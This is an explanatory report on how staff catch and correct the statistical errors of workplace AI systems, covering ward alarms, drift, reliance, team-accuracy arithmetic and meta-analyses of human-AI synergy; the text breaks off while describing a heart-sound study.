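# How staff can catch and correct an AI system's errors: understanding, communication and takeover in human-AI teams

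## What does it mean for an AI system to fail statistically?

Many of the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that people use at work are estimators. Developers fit a model to many past cases, and the model uses the details of a new case to produce an output, such as a risk score, a diagnosis, a steering command, a benefit decision or computer code. A *statistical failure* occurs when the system is wrong on some share of its cases while it appears to run normally. A *breakdown* is an obvious failure, such as a crash, a blank screen or a fault alarm.

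When a system breaks down, staff know that they must manage without it, and many workplaces rehearse for that. A wrong risk score gives them no such cue, because it is displayed in the same way as a correct one. There may also be no hardware or software fault for an engineer to repair.

Whether a failure counts as statistical depends on what staff can see, whatever its cause. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship had lost its satellite signal, and the system went on estimating its position by extrapolation. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. An engineer would call this an equipment fault, but for the crew it was like a statistical failure, because the system kept supplying positions that were wrong.

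One response to such errors is to improve the model, which makes them less frequent but seldom eliminates them. Another is to organize the work so that staff understand the outputs well enough to accept the correct ones and step in on the wrong ones.

### A ward alarm in numbers

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients on general hospital wards, 50 will deteriorate, meaning they will die on the ward or need intensive care. An alarm assesses every patient. Its *sensitivity*, the share of deteriorating patients for whom it sounds, is 90%. Its *specificity*, the share of stable patients for whom it stays silent, is also 90%. It therefore sounds for 45 of the 50 deteriorating patients and, wrongly, for 95 of the 950 stable ones, so 45 of its 140 alarms are true. Of the 860 patients who get no alarm, 5 deteriorate.

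Staff who want to correct this alarm's errors have two jobs. One is to check the alarms it raises. They have a list of 140 names, and the system prompts them to go and look at each one. They need to weed out the 95 false alarms without dismissing any of the 45 real ones.

Staff's other job is to find the patients the system missed, with no alarm to identify them. These 5 patients are among the 860 for whom no alarm sounded, or one in 172. If each review took five minutes, staff could check all the alarms in just under 12 hours but would need about 72 hours to review everyone else. A nurse who is excellent at recognising false alarms may still never find a missed patient, because checking alarms only takes her to patients for whom the alarm sounded.

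A single accuracy figure does not show any of this. The alarm classifies 900 of every 1,000 patients correctly, whereas a device that never sounded would classify 950 correctly and be useless. The share of true alarms is low mainly because deterioration is rare. If half of the patients deteriorated, nine out of ten of the same device's alarms would be true. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) pointed out that designers often set an alarm without considering the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the people or machines being monitored, and that the resulting false alarms commonly lead operators to neglect the device.

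Alarms in actual use have much the same structure. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on the records of 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system, of which 4.6% ended in death on a ward or transfer from a ward to intensive care. The table shows some of its counts, scaled to 1,000 stays, beside the example. eCART is a machine-learning score, and the Epic Deterioration Index is the most widely available AI score of this type.

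| Alarm | Alarms | True alarms | Stays without an alarm | Missed | Misses among silent stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example (90% and 90%) | 140 | 45 | 860 | 5 | 1 in 172 |
| eCART, threshold 94 | 203 | 39 | 797 | 7 | 1 in 107 |
| Epic index, threshold 41 | 335 | 38 | 665 | 8 | 1 in 80 |
| Epic index, threshold 54 | 105 | 25 | 895 | 21 | 1 in 42 |

The two rows for the Epic index show the same model at different thresholds. Raising the threshold from 41 to 54 removes about two-thirds of the alarms and more than doubles the misses. Whoever picks the threshold therefore decides how much of the staff's work is checking alarms and how much is finding cases the model missed, but may not think of it as a decision about staff.

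Several of the researchers who ran this comparison also developed eCART, so its lead over its rivals is worth confirming elsewhere. The problem also occurs without AI. The National Early Warning Score, which a nurse can work out without a computer, missed about as many deteriorations as eCART at the thresholds the researchers matched, although it raised many more alarms.

The counts in the table also make the technology look considerably better than a stricter test would, because they credit an alarm at any point in the stay before the patient deteriorated. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) applied a stricter test to nearly 1.8 million admissions, counting every reading separately. Of the readings from the 24 hours before a deterioration, 51.8% were at or above the moderate-risk threshold. Of all readings at or above that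 threshold, 9.0% were followed by a deterioration within 24 hours.

### Drift

An error rate measured before deployment may not hold afterwards, because the cases, the inputs or the system can change. The resulting change in the error rate is called *drift*. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (2026) distinguishes dataset drift from concept drift. In dataset drift, the inputs change, as when a laboratory buys new instruments that give different values. In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, as when new treatment guidelines alter what happens to patients with a given set of readings.

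Suppose the ward alarm's sensitivity drifts from 90% to 60% while its specificity stays the same. The alarm now sounds for 30 of the 50 deteriorating patients and, as before, for 95 stable ones. Total alarms fall from 140 to 125, and misses rise from 5 to 20.

A ward manager would learn little from the alarm count. Chance alone would typically move it by ten or so between one group of 1,000 patients and the next, so a fall of 15 would not stand out. The nurses who check the alarms would find that about one in four is true, down from one in three. They could easily conclude that the alarm had become too sensitive and ask for a higher threshold, which would cause more misses.

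The missed patients eventually deteriorate, and staff notice them. But these cases appear one at a time, on different wards and shifts, so even 20 of them will only look like a pattern to somebody who is counting. The count is also hard to interpret, because an alarm changes what happens next. If a nurse responds to a true alarm and the treatment works, the records may show a stable patient and a false alarm.

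*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) gives an example of drift in practice. The study followed four clinical AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody altered the models or their thresholds. One system predicted deterioration among inpatients. The probability that it gave a randomly chosen deteriorating patient a higher score than a randomly chosen stable one fell from 0.82 before deployment to 0.78 after the sixth month.

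Its *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and the share of outputs that prove correct, worsened earlier and more than its ranking did. Kopanitsa measured calibration with a slope that equals 1 when the stated risks are spread out as widely as the real ones and falls below 1 when the stated risks are too extreme. The slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88 in the first six months, while the ranking hardly changed, and then to 0.71. The scores would have looked normal to hospital staff throughout.

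The decline was more closely associated with missing and late input data than with changes in the patients' demographics, though this was in only one organisation. The fall of 0.04 in ranking is probably smaller than the drop assumed in the ward example. The delay in detecting a decline matters as much as its size. True outcomes arrived within one to three days for the deterioration model, but took two to eight weeks for a system that supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics.

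### Teams, trust and reliance

Research on how people work with fallible machines is older than current AI systems, and most of its vocabulary comes from work on automation in general. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* (2022), written for the military, adopts a definition of a *human-AI team* as one or more people and one or more AI systems that have to collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. The text does not assume that teammates are equals. It notes general agreement in the literature that the human should be in charge, partly because people carry the legal and moral responsibility and partly because they work better when they stay engaged.

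Some researchers dislike the word "team". The committee quotes Ben Shneiderman, who fears that talk of teammates will mislead users about what they are getting and prefers terms such as "supertools". The committee keeps the metaphor because it directs attention to what each party must do and know for the other to succeed. Under the committee's standard, a team requires interdependence and a degree of autonomy, so a simple ward alarm is closer to a tool. The label matters little here, because the nurse's results depend on the alarm's errors either way.

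Trust and reliance are easy to confuse. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, and it also depends on other factors, such as workload, self-confidence and lack of time. For example, a nurse may distrust an alarm but follow it anyway because she has eleven other patients.

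Parasuraman and Riley call it *misuse* when people rely on automation too much and *disuse* when they neglect it. Lee and See give an example of each. Pilots who trusted an Airbus A320's autopilot failed to take manual control as it crashed the aircraft, and some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley also describe *abuse*, in which designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do.

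Recent work on AI applies the same idea to single outputs. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting outputs that are right and rejecting outputs that are wrong. *Over-reliance* is accepting wrong outputs, and *under-reliance* is rejecting right ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured these kinds of reliance and found that researchers still define appropriate reliance in several ways. They insist that agreement with the AI is a poor measure of appropriate reliance, since a person who accepts every output has shown no ability to tell right ones from wrong ones.

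The ward example shows why, if silence also counts as an output. A nurse who always follows the alarm accepts 900 right outputs and 100 wrong ones (95 false alarms and 5 misleading silences). She over-relies in 100 cases and never under-relies. A colleague who has heard too many false alarms ignores them all and treats every patient as stable. He rightly rejects the 95 false alarms and rightly accepts 855 silences, so he relies appropriately in 950 cases, compared with her 900. But he misses all 50 deteriorating patients, while she misses 5. A count of appropriate reliance should therefore be reported with a measure of the harm each kind of mistake causes.

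*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. Researchers usually distinguish errors of commission from errors of omission. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong suggestion, as when a nurse escalates after an alarm even though the patient looks well and has normal readings. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. Automation bias is only one cause of over-reliance. A nurse who leaves a patient the alarm missed alone because every reading looks normal has accepted a wrong output, but she had no contrary evidence to overlook, so better information might have helped her where more willpower would not.

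A *mental model* is what a person believes about how a system works and where it fails. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), drawing on earlier studies of trust, say that an accurate mental model lets an operator understand and predict what the system will do. The most useful part for catching errors is knowledge of the *error boundary*, the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. A nurse might learn that the alarm tends to miss patients whose blood results have not come back. She could then check those patients first, which would narrow her search for silent misses from 860 people to a few dozen. Drift threatens this knowledge as well as the alarm, because the boundary may have moved since she learned it.

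### Observability, predictability and directability

Much of a person's mental model of a machine depends on what the machine lets them see and do. In *No AI Is an Island*, Johnson and Vera (2019) draw from the teamwork literature three properties that a machine teammate should have.

*Observability* is how clearly others can see a teammate's relevant status, past and present, and the information it has about the task and its surroundings. On the ward, a screen might show which readings went into a score and how old they are. *Predictability* means that a teammate's future actions are regular enough for others to plan around. An experienced nurse, for example, should be able to say beforehand what sort of patient will set off the alarm. *Directability* is the capacity to influence a teammate's behaviour and to be influenced in return. It covers direct commands, such as changing a threshold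 for one patient, and milder forms such as a warning or a suggestion. Johnson and Vera mean all three to apply in both directions, and they remark that machines are poor at observing the people who work with them.

Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The early Roomba moved randomly. A later model mapped the room, which made it more efficient and let its owner see which areas were clean (observability), see how long the job would take (predictability) and set its working hours (directability). Although the designers were aiming for full automation, they ended up adding ways for a person to take part.

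Johnson and Vera connect these properties with trust. They argue that people tend to trust a machine blindly or not at all because it offers few clues to its competence. They call this problem "invisible incompetence", and their examples include pilots who did not know the limits of their automation and image-recognition models that make errors after tiny changes in the input. They support their argument with examples and earlier literature, but the article contains no experiment showing that observable systems lead to better decisions.

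The vacuum cleaner's errors are easy to check because anyone can look at the floor. The ward alarm is harder to check because the truth about a patient isn't available when the nurse needs it. A screen can display every input and every step of the calculation but still can't mark an output as wrong, because the system has no separate access to the right answer. It can only show indirect signs of a possible error, such as an unusual case, missing data or a score close to the threshold. Whether staff can use these signs to make correct decisions has to be tested.

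### The argument as premises

In the National Academies committee's judgment, the common assumption that a human-AI team will do better than either party alone holds only if the humans can understand and predict the system's behaviour, trust it to an appropriate degree, make accurate decisions with its input, and control it in time. Relying on staff to catch and correct errors therefore depends on four conditions, any of which might not be met in a given workplace.

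1. *Errors will occur.* The system will go on getting a share of cases wrong in ordinary use, usually without any sign of a fault. To test this, one measures the error rate after deployment, and repeats the measurement because of drift. If the errors that matter became so rare that looking for them cost more than it saved, the argument would lose its point.

2. *Staff can tell wrong outputs from right ones.* The test is to give people a mixture of both and to compare how often they accept each kind. Someone who accepts 80% of the right outputs and 80% of the wrong ones has no power to discriminate, however sensible the overall figure looks. Alarms and silences need separate tests, because checking a prompt and searching without one are different tasks.

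3. *Communication and training improve that ability.* Communication here covers whatever the system displays about its inputs, its confidence and its reasons, and training covers what staff learn about its error boundary. A fair test compares people who have the feature with people who do not, and asks whether the gap between their acceptance of right and of wrong outputs widens. A warning that merely makes staff more suspicious would reduce over-reliance and increase under-reliance by the same stroke.

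4. *Staff have the time, skill and authority to act.* Acting may mean an *override*, in which a person replaces a single output with her own decision, or a *takeover*, in which she assumes control of a running process, as a pilot does from an autopilot. A NATO working group that the committee cites lists freedom of choice, time to engage with the system and the ability to affect its behaviour among the requirements for meaningful human control. Evidence on this premise has to come largely from workplaces, since a typical laboratory task hands its participants a manageable caseload and full permission to disagree with the machine.

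## When does a team do better than the AI or the person alone?

Staff who correct an AI system's errors will also overturn some of its right outputs. The team is more accurate than the AI alone only if staff fix more errors than they introduce, which is hard when most outputs are right.

Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, the share of its outputs that are right. Let *k* be the chance that staff keep a right output, and *d* the chance that they put a wrong one right. The final decision can be right for two reasons. Either the AI was right and staff kept its output, which happens in *p*·*k* of all cases, or the AI was wrong and staff repaired the error, which happens in (1 − *p*)·*d* of them. The sum is the team's accuracy, *T*:

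*T* = *p*·*k* + (1 − *p*)·*d*

Without staff, the AI gets *p* of the cases right. Staff add (1 − *p*)·*d* by repairing errors and subtract *p*·(1 − *k*) by overturning right outputs. The team therefore beats the AI only if

(1 − *p*)·*d* > *p*·(1 − *k*)

Suppose the AI is right in 90% of cases and staff overturn 5% of its right outputs. They then introduce errors in 4.5% of all cases. The AI was wrong in only 10% of cases, so staff must correct more than 45% of its errors for the team to do better than the AI alone. If the AI is right in 99% of cases and staff overturn just 1% of its right outputs, they introduce errors in 0.99% of all cases. The AI was wrong in only 1% of cases, so staff must correct more than 99% of its errors.

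| AI accuracy | Right outputs overturned | Cases spoiled per 10,000 | AI errors per 10,000 | Errors staff must repair to beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 400 | 2,000 | more than 20% |
| 90% | 5% | 450 | 1,000 | more than 45% |
| 95% | 5% | 475 | 500 | more than 95% |
| 99% | 5% | 495 | 100 | impossible |
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 1,000 | more than 9% |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 100 | more than 99% |

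Staff who improve on one system's accuracy can make the results of a better system worse. If a system is right 90% of the time, and staff keep 95% of its right outputs and correct 60% of its wrong ones, the team is right 91.5% of the time. If the employer switches to a system that is right 99% of the time and staff keep and correct outputs at the same rates, the team's accuracy rises to about 94.7%, which is below the 99% the new system would achieve alone. In practice, staff might override a better system less often, but its remaining errors might also be harder to spot.

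Some ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones is not enough either. A reviewer who accepts 95% of right outputs and 70% of wrong ones has some of this ability, but if the AI is right 90% of the time, her team scores 88.5%, which is worse than the AI alone.

In a yes-or-no task, anyone who rejects a wrong answer automatically gives the right one. When there are more possible answers, the person also has to find the right one, so *d* can be much lower than the share of errors that staff reject. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) includes results for 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence and was right only 46 times. With one form of AI assistance, participants adopted 77.0% of the right suggestions and 61.0% of the wrong ones. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they answered correctly only 28.9% of the time. Participants therefore corrected only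 about 11% of the wrong suggestions, although they rejected 39% of them.

### Why general distrust does not help

A manager who worries about over-reliance might tell staff to be more sceptical. Suppose that in a yes-or-no task they respond by overriding a share *q* of outputs, whether or not the AI is right. Then *k* = 1 − *q* and *d* = *q*, and the formula becomes

*T* = *p* − *q*·(2*p* − 1)

Whenever *p* is above 0.5, the term in brackets is positive, so every override lowers the expected accuracy. If an AI system is right 90% of the time and a reviewer accepts 80% of its outputs, whether they are right or wrong, the team will be right 74% of the time. If she accepted only 60%, the team would be right 58% of the time.

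The number of overrides matters less than which outputs staff override. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is right in 66.7% of cases and people who follow it in 66.7% of cases. At this same rate of reliance, the team is right every time if people override exactly the wrong outputs, but only 33.3% of the time if they override only right ones.

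Professionals also make overrides that are no better than random. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who set bail after seeing an algorithm's recommendation. A court learns how a defendant behaves on release only if it releases him, so the researchers developed statistical methods to deal with the missing outcomes. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it, and most judges chose their overrides no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. An average over all the judges would hide that a few of them should be overriding it.

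Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. For cases where the person and the AI disagree, they compare participants with two imagined decision-makers. The first, an ideal one, sees both answers and picks whichever is more likely to be right. The second chooses just as well but has to follow the AI exactly as often as the participants did. The gap between the two decision-makers is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little overall. The gap between the second decision-maker and the participants is the loss from following the AI in the wrong cases.

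Guo and colleagues applied this to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law-school entrance exam with the help of an AI about as accurate as they were. The participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this caused little of their loss in performance, which came mostly from following it in the wrong cases. The estimate of the ideal is generous because Guo and colleagues fitted it to the same data, although they report that their conclusions held under a more cautious method. These results suggest that a warning that only lowered people's trust in the AI would have addressed the smaller problem of following it too often.

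### When some errors cost more than others

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but on a hospital ward a patient can die if staff miss a deterioration, while a false alarm usually takes up a few minutes of a nurse's time. Per 1,000 patients, the hypothetical ward alarm makes 100 errors, of which 95 are false alarms and 5 are misses. Suppose nurses check its 140 alarms and dismiss 80 of the 95 false ones and 3 of the 45 real ones. Errors fall from 100 to 23 and accuracy rises from 90% to 97.7%, but misses rise from 5 to 8. If a miss does more than about 27 times as much harm as a false alarm, the hospital would have done better to act on every alarm.

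A team can also do less harm than the AI alone even when it is less accurate. Suppose the nurses accept every alarm and also check the patients who didn't trigger one. They find 3 of the 5 missed patients but wrongly escalate 40 stable ones. Accuracy falls from 90% to 86.3%, but the team still does less harm than the alarm alone if a miss is more than about 13 times as bad as a false alarm.

The formula can allow for this by multiplying (1 − *p*)·*d* by the average harm of the errors that staff repair, and *p*·(1 − *k*) by the average harm of those they introduce. Somebody has to decide how bad each kind of error is, and an employer who reports only accuracy in effect treats them as equally bad.

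### What the experiments found

Researchers compare a human-AI team with the person alone and the AI alone. The team achieves *augmentation* if it does better than the person alone, and *synergy* if it does better than both. A team can easily achieve augmentation without synergy, for example when a person who performs poorly alone follows most of a strong AI's advice.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest synthesis of experiments on mostly non-generative systems. The researchers searched for papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of the 5,126 papers the search returned, 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes because many experiments tested several versions of a system or scored performance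 in several ways.

Each result is a *Hedges' g*, which puts different measures of performance on one scale. It is the difference between the team's average score and the baseline's, divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for sample size. For synergy, the baseline is the person or the AI, whichever did better alone. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

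On average the teams achieved augmentation (*g* = 0.64) but not synergy (*g* = −0.23). If scores in an experiment had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a synergy of −0.23 would mean that the team scored 2.3 points below the better of the person and the AI. The augmentation figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers found signs of publication bias in favour of studies where AI helped people. They found no such signs for synergy.

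In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same researchers later did a similar analysis for generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the numbers. The October 2026 release covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
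| AI systems | Mostly non-generative | Generative only |
| Augmentation, *g* (95% interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes for augmentation | 370 | 1,955 |
| Synergy, *g* (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes for synergy | 370 | 171 |

The synergy figure for generative AI is based on much less evidence than the augmentation figure. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come with a measurement of the AI alone, and those 171 come from 54 experiments. The rest can show that people do better with AI, but not whether the AI would have done even better alone. When the researchers left out eight experiments with unusual results, the synergy estimate shrank to −0.20 but was still clearly negative.

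Using AI agents to run the analysis adds some risk of error. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, as did an agent built on a different company's model. Its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and it found no wrong figures among the extracted results. These checks were small, and the researchers call for larger independent ones.

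### Why some teams gain and others lose

The results behind these averages vary widely. For synergy, *I*², an estimate of how much of the variation between effect sizes reflects something other than sampling error, was 97.7% in the 2024 analysis and 93.8% in the update. Among the decision tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues scored by accuracy, 140 of 315 effect sizes were positive. An average of −0.23 is therefore a poor forecast for any particular workplace. The researchers looked for features of the experiments, known as *moderators*, that might explain the differences.

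Teams beat both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). The researchers illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same interface and an AI with the same 73% accuracy for several tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, 4 points below the AI alone. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. To raise accuracy from 73% to 90%, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they also overturned any of its right answers.

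Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Another part of the explanation may be that a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output in more than 95% of the systems they studied. Someone who is better than the AI can match her solo score by ignoring it, so any useful suggestion she accepts raises her score. A person who is worse than the AI has to accept its answer in most disagreements just to equal its score, and she may not know that she should.

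Synergy also varied with the type of task. It averaged −0.27 in decision tasks, where people chose between options or gave a number, and 0.19 in creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended such as a text. The difference was statistically significant, but the creation average came from only 34 effect sizes and was not significantly different from zero. Most error-catching at work resembles a decision task, since staff have to accept or reject what the system gives them.

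Explanations and displayed confidence made little difference. Average synergy was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them. It was −0.12 when people could see the AI's confidence and −0.29 when they could not. Neither difference was statistically significant. Average synergy was the same for experts and non-experts, at −0.23. The experiments being compared also differed in many other ways, so a well-designed explanation or confidence display could still help in a particular job.

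Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the pooled result is too pessimistic because participants had so little chance to learn. They re-analysed the same 74 studies and found that the typical one was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Average synergy was 0.30 when people had both explanations and feedback, and −0.31 when they had explanations without feedback. The 0.30 figure comes from only 24 effect sizes, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback within an experiment, so other features of the studies that provided it could explain the difference. Still, a nurse who has worked with an alarm for a year knows things about it that a participant cannot learn in half an hour.

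In the generative AI studies, Vaccaro and colleagues found greater augmentation where the AI explained its output, and greater augmentation and synergy where the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. They treat these results as exploratory because they tested many moderators without correcting for the number of tests.

Teams do better than either the person or the AI alone on some decision tasks. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) covers court rulings that usually follow when a defendant fails to respond to a claim. An AI assistant made recommendations on the requirements that reviewers had to check. Assisted reviewers generally did better than both unassisted reviewers and the assistant alone. They caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from adopting its correct recommendations than they lost by accepting the remaining mistakes. This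 task may suit a team well because reviewers can check each legal requirement against documents instead of waiting for an outcome.

### Should a stronger AI work alone?

If the AI is more accurate than both the person and the team, an employer could let it decide alone and move the staff to more useful work. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that, on the measures used in their 2024 sample, the better of the two alone would on average have outperformed the team. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Goh and colleagues (2024) in which physicians had a median diagnostic-reasoning score of 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the formula implies that each improvement in the AI makes it harder for staff to add anything.

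People may also have nothing to add to what the AI knows. Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews and found that the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from seeing the participants' answers. Training the participants to rely on the AI more wisely would not have made the team much better than the AI alone, because they knew very little that the AI did not.

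Defenders of human review have four main replies, and the evidence for them differs.

An AI system may drift, becoming less accurate than it was when the employer chose it. Kopanitsa's study of four clinical systems found that this does happen. Staff who keep 95% of right outputs and repair 60% of wrong ones lower the accuracy of a 99% system, but raise it if the system falls below about 92%. Having them review every case is still an inefficient safeguard, because they lower accuracy by more than 4 percentage points while the system is at 99% and raise it by only 1.5 points if the system falls to 90%. An employer could instead check a sample of outputs against what later happened, and bring staff back in if accuracy drops, though this works less well where outcomes take weeks to arrive. The evidence supports monitoring the AI, but does not show that reviewing every case makes up for drift.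 Neither meta-analysis tests this, since neither follows the accuracy of deployed systems over time.

**Unfamiliar cases.** An AI that is better than staff on average may be worse than them on unfamiliar cases. Suppose it is right 99% of the time on the 90% of cases that are familiar and 59% of the time on the rest, for 95% overall. If the same staff reviewed everything, accuracy would fall to about 93%. If they reviewed only the unfamiliar cases, it would rise to about 97%. The employer would need a rule for identifying those cases.

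The data support this reply better than the others, though only indirectly. Teams gained where people were stronger than the AI, as one would expect if human help is most useful where the AI is weak. But that finding comes from comparing whole experiments, and a case that is hard for the AI may be hard for people too. On the low-confidence questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could have been chance. Margondai and colleagues list novel problems among the areas where people keep an advantage, but they also warn that several of these advantages shrank or disappeared while they were writing. An employer therefore has to test whether its own staff do better than the AI on the cases it plans to send them.

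**Rare, severe errors.** Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in settings such as radiology and bail, it may be worth keeping people involved if they reduce the number of rare but severe errors, even when the AI is more accurate and cheaper on average. The ward example shows that this can be true. In practice, it depends on whether staff catch these errors. The meta-analyses provide no evidence that they do, and the pooled data cannot settle the question because many of the experiments measured only overall accuracy. Short experiments are also poorly suited to answering it. If a severe error occurs once in 1,000 cases and each participant sees 30 cases, only about one participant in 33 will see one.

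**Accountability.** In some jobs the law or professional ethics requires a person to take the decision, however accurate the AI is. The employer must then choose between a person with AI and a person without it, and in both meta-analyses people did better with AI. Neither meta-analysis shows that the person makes the AI's decisions more accurate. Someone who signs whatever the system produces has a *k* of 1 and a *d* of 0, so the team is exactly as accurate as the AI alone.

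## Do staff notice when the system is wrong?

Staff can correct an error only if something makes them doubt the output. A nurse may look at a patient, see that the AI system's alarm should have sounded, and call a doctor. She may also notice over several weeks that the alarm is missing more patients than it used to, and start checking patients she would not have checked before.

Staff can spot a single wrong output without noticing that the error rate has risen, and they can notice the rise without spotting the individual errors. To spot a wrong output, a person needs evidence about that case from outside the system, such as the patient's appearance, a document or her own reading of an X-ray. To notice a rise in the error rate, she has to compare recent cases with earlier ones, and she may not know which of those outputs were right. A nurse who correctly overrules the alarm five times in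 a month may treat each error as a one-off, while a hospital statistician may know that the alarm has got worse but not know which patients it is missing today.

### Spotting a single wrong output

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that the suggestions came from an AI system and others that they came from an experienced radiologist.

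The radiologists performed about 40% better when the suggestion was right than when it was wrong, and the other physicians about 38% better. Among the other physicians, 42% gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received a wrong suggestion, and only 17% were right both times. Among the radiologists, 28% were wrong both times and 28% were right both times.

On average, the physicians rated the wrong suggestions as poorer advice than the correct ones, and this difference was much clearer among radiologists than among the others. The physicians were also less confident in the diagnoses they got wrong. Many of them therefore had some doubt about a bad suggestion but accepted it anyway.

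Every participant received advice, so the experiment cannot show how they would have done on the same X-rays without it. Some of the gap may come from the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. A trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* has the same limitation, because it had no group working without AI. In that trial, 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Physicians whose ChatGPT answers contained planted errors scored significantly lower than those who got error-free answers, even though all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

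Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods did include unaided work in an experiment described in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each assessed ten patient cases. In some conditions they saw an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care. They rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10, and did well if they rated the emergencies higher than the other patients.

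*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) explains the three researchers' method, Joint Activity Testing. Testers choose cases on which the AI performs well, moderately and badly, have people work through them with the AI, and report the team's results separately for each level of AI performance. Participants distinguished emergencies from other patients 53% to 67% better than they did unaided when the AI's predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading.

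A loss can exceed 100% because the measure can reverse. If an unaided nurse rates emergencies 4 points higher than patients in no danger, a 100% loss means the gap disappears. A 120% loss means she rates the emergencies 0.8 points lower than the other patients.

An average would hide this. Suppose three predictions in four improve performance by 60% and the fourth worsens it by 108%, the midpoints of the two ranges. Performance still rises by 18% on average, so a hospital that looked only at the average would conclude that the tool was helping.

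The participants had the necessary skill: AI Frontiers reports that nurses working alone easily handled some cases the AI struggled with, but misjudged those same cases when its predictions misled them. The researchers' follow-up analyses suggest that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. The researchers found no sign that participants were being lazy or had consciously handed the decision over. Almost all participants were students, however, and the researchers are promoting the method, so a hospital would want to see the result repeated with its own nurses.

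Staff who agree with a wrong output may be following it, or they may have made the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* separates the two by running the AI in every consultation but showing its suggestions in only some. When physicians could see a wrong suggestion, they gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the wrong suggestion was hidden, they still gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40%). This difference was not statistically significant. Even if it is real, much of the agreement probably arose because the cases that misled the AI also misled the physicians. Telling staff to be more vigilant would do little for such cases.

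### Noticing that the error rate has risen

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians notice when an AI system gets steadily worse. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced physicians. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal, using two visualisations of the sound and an AI recommendation. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy in validation as 96%.

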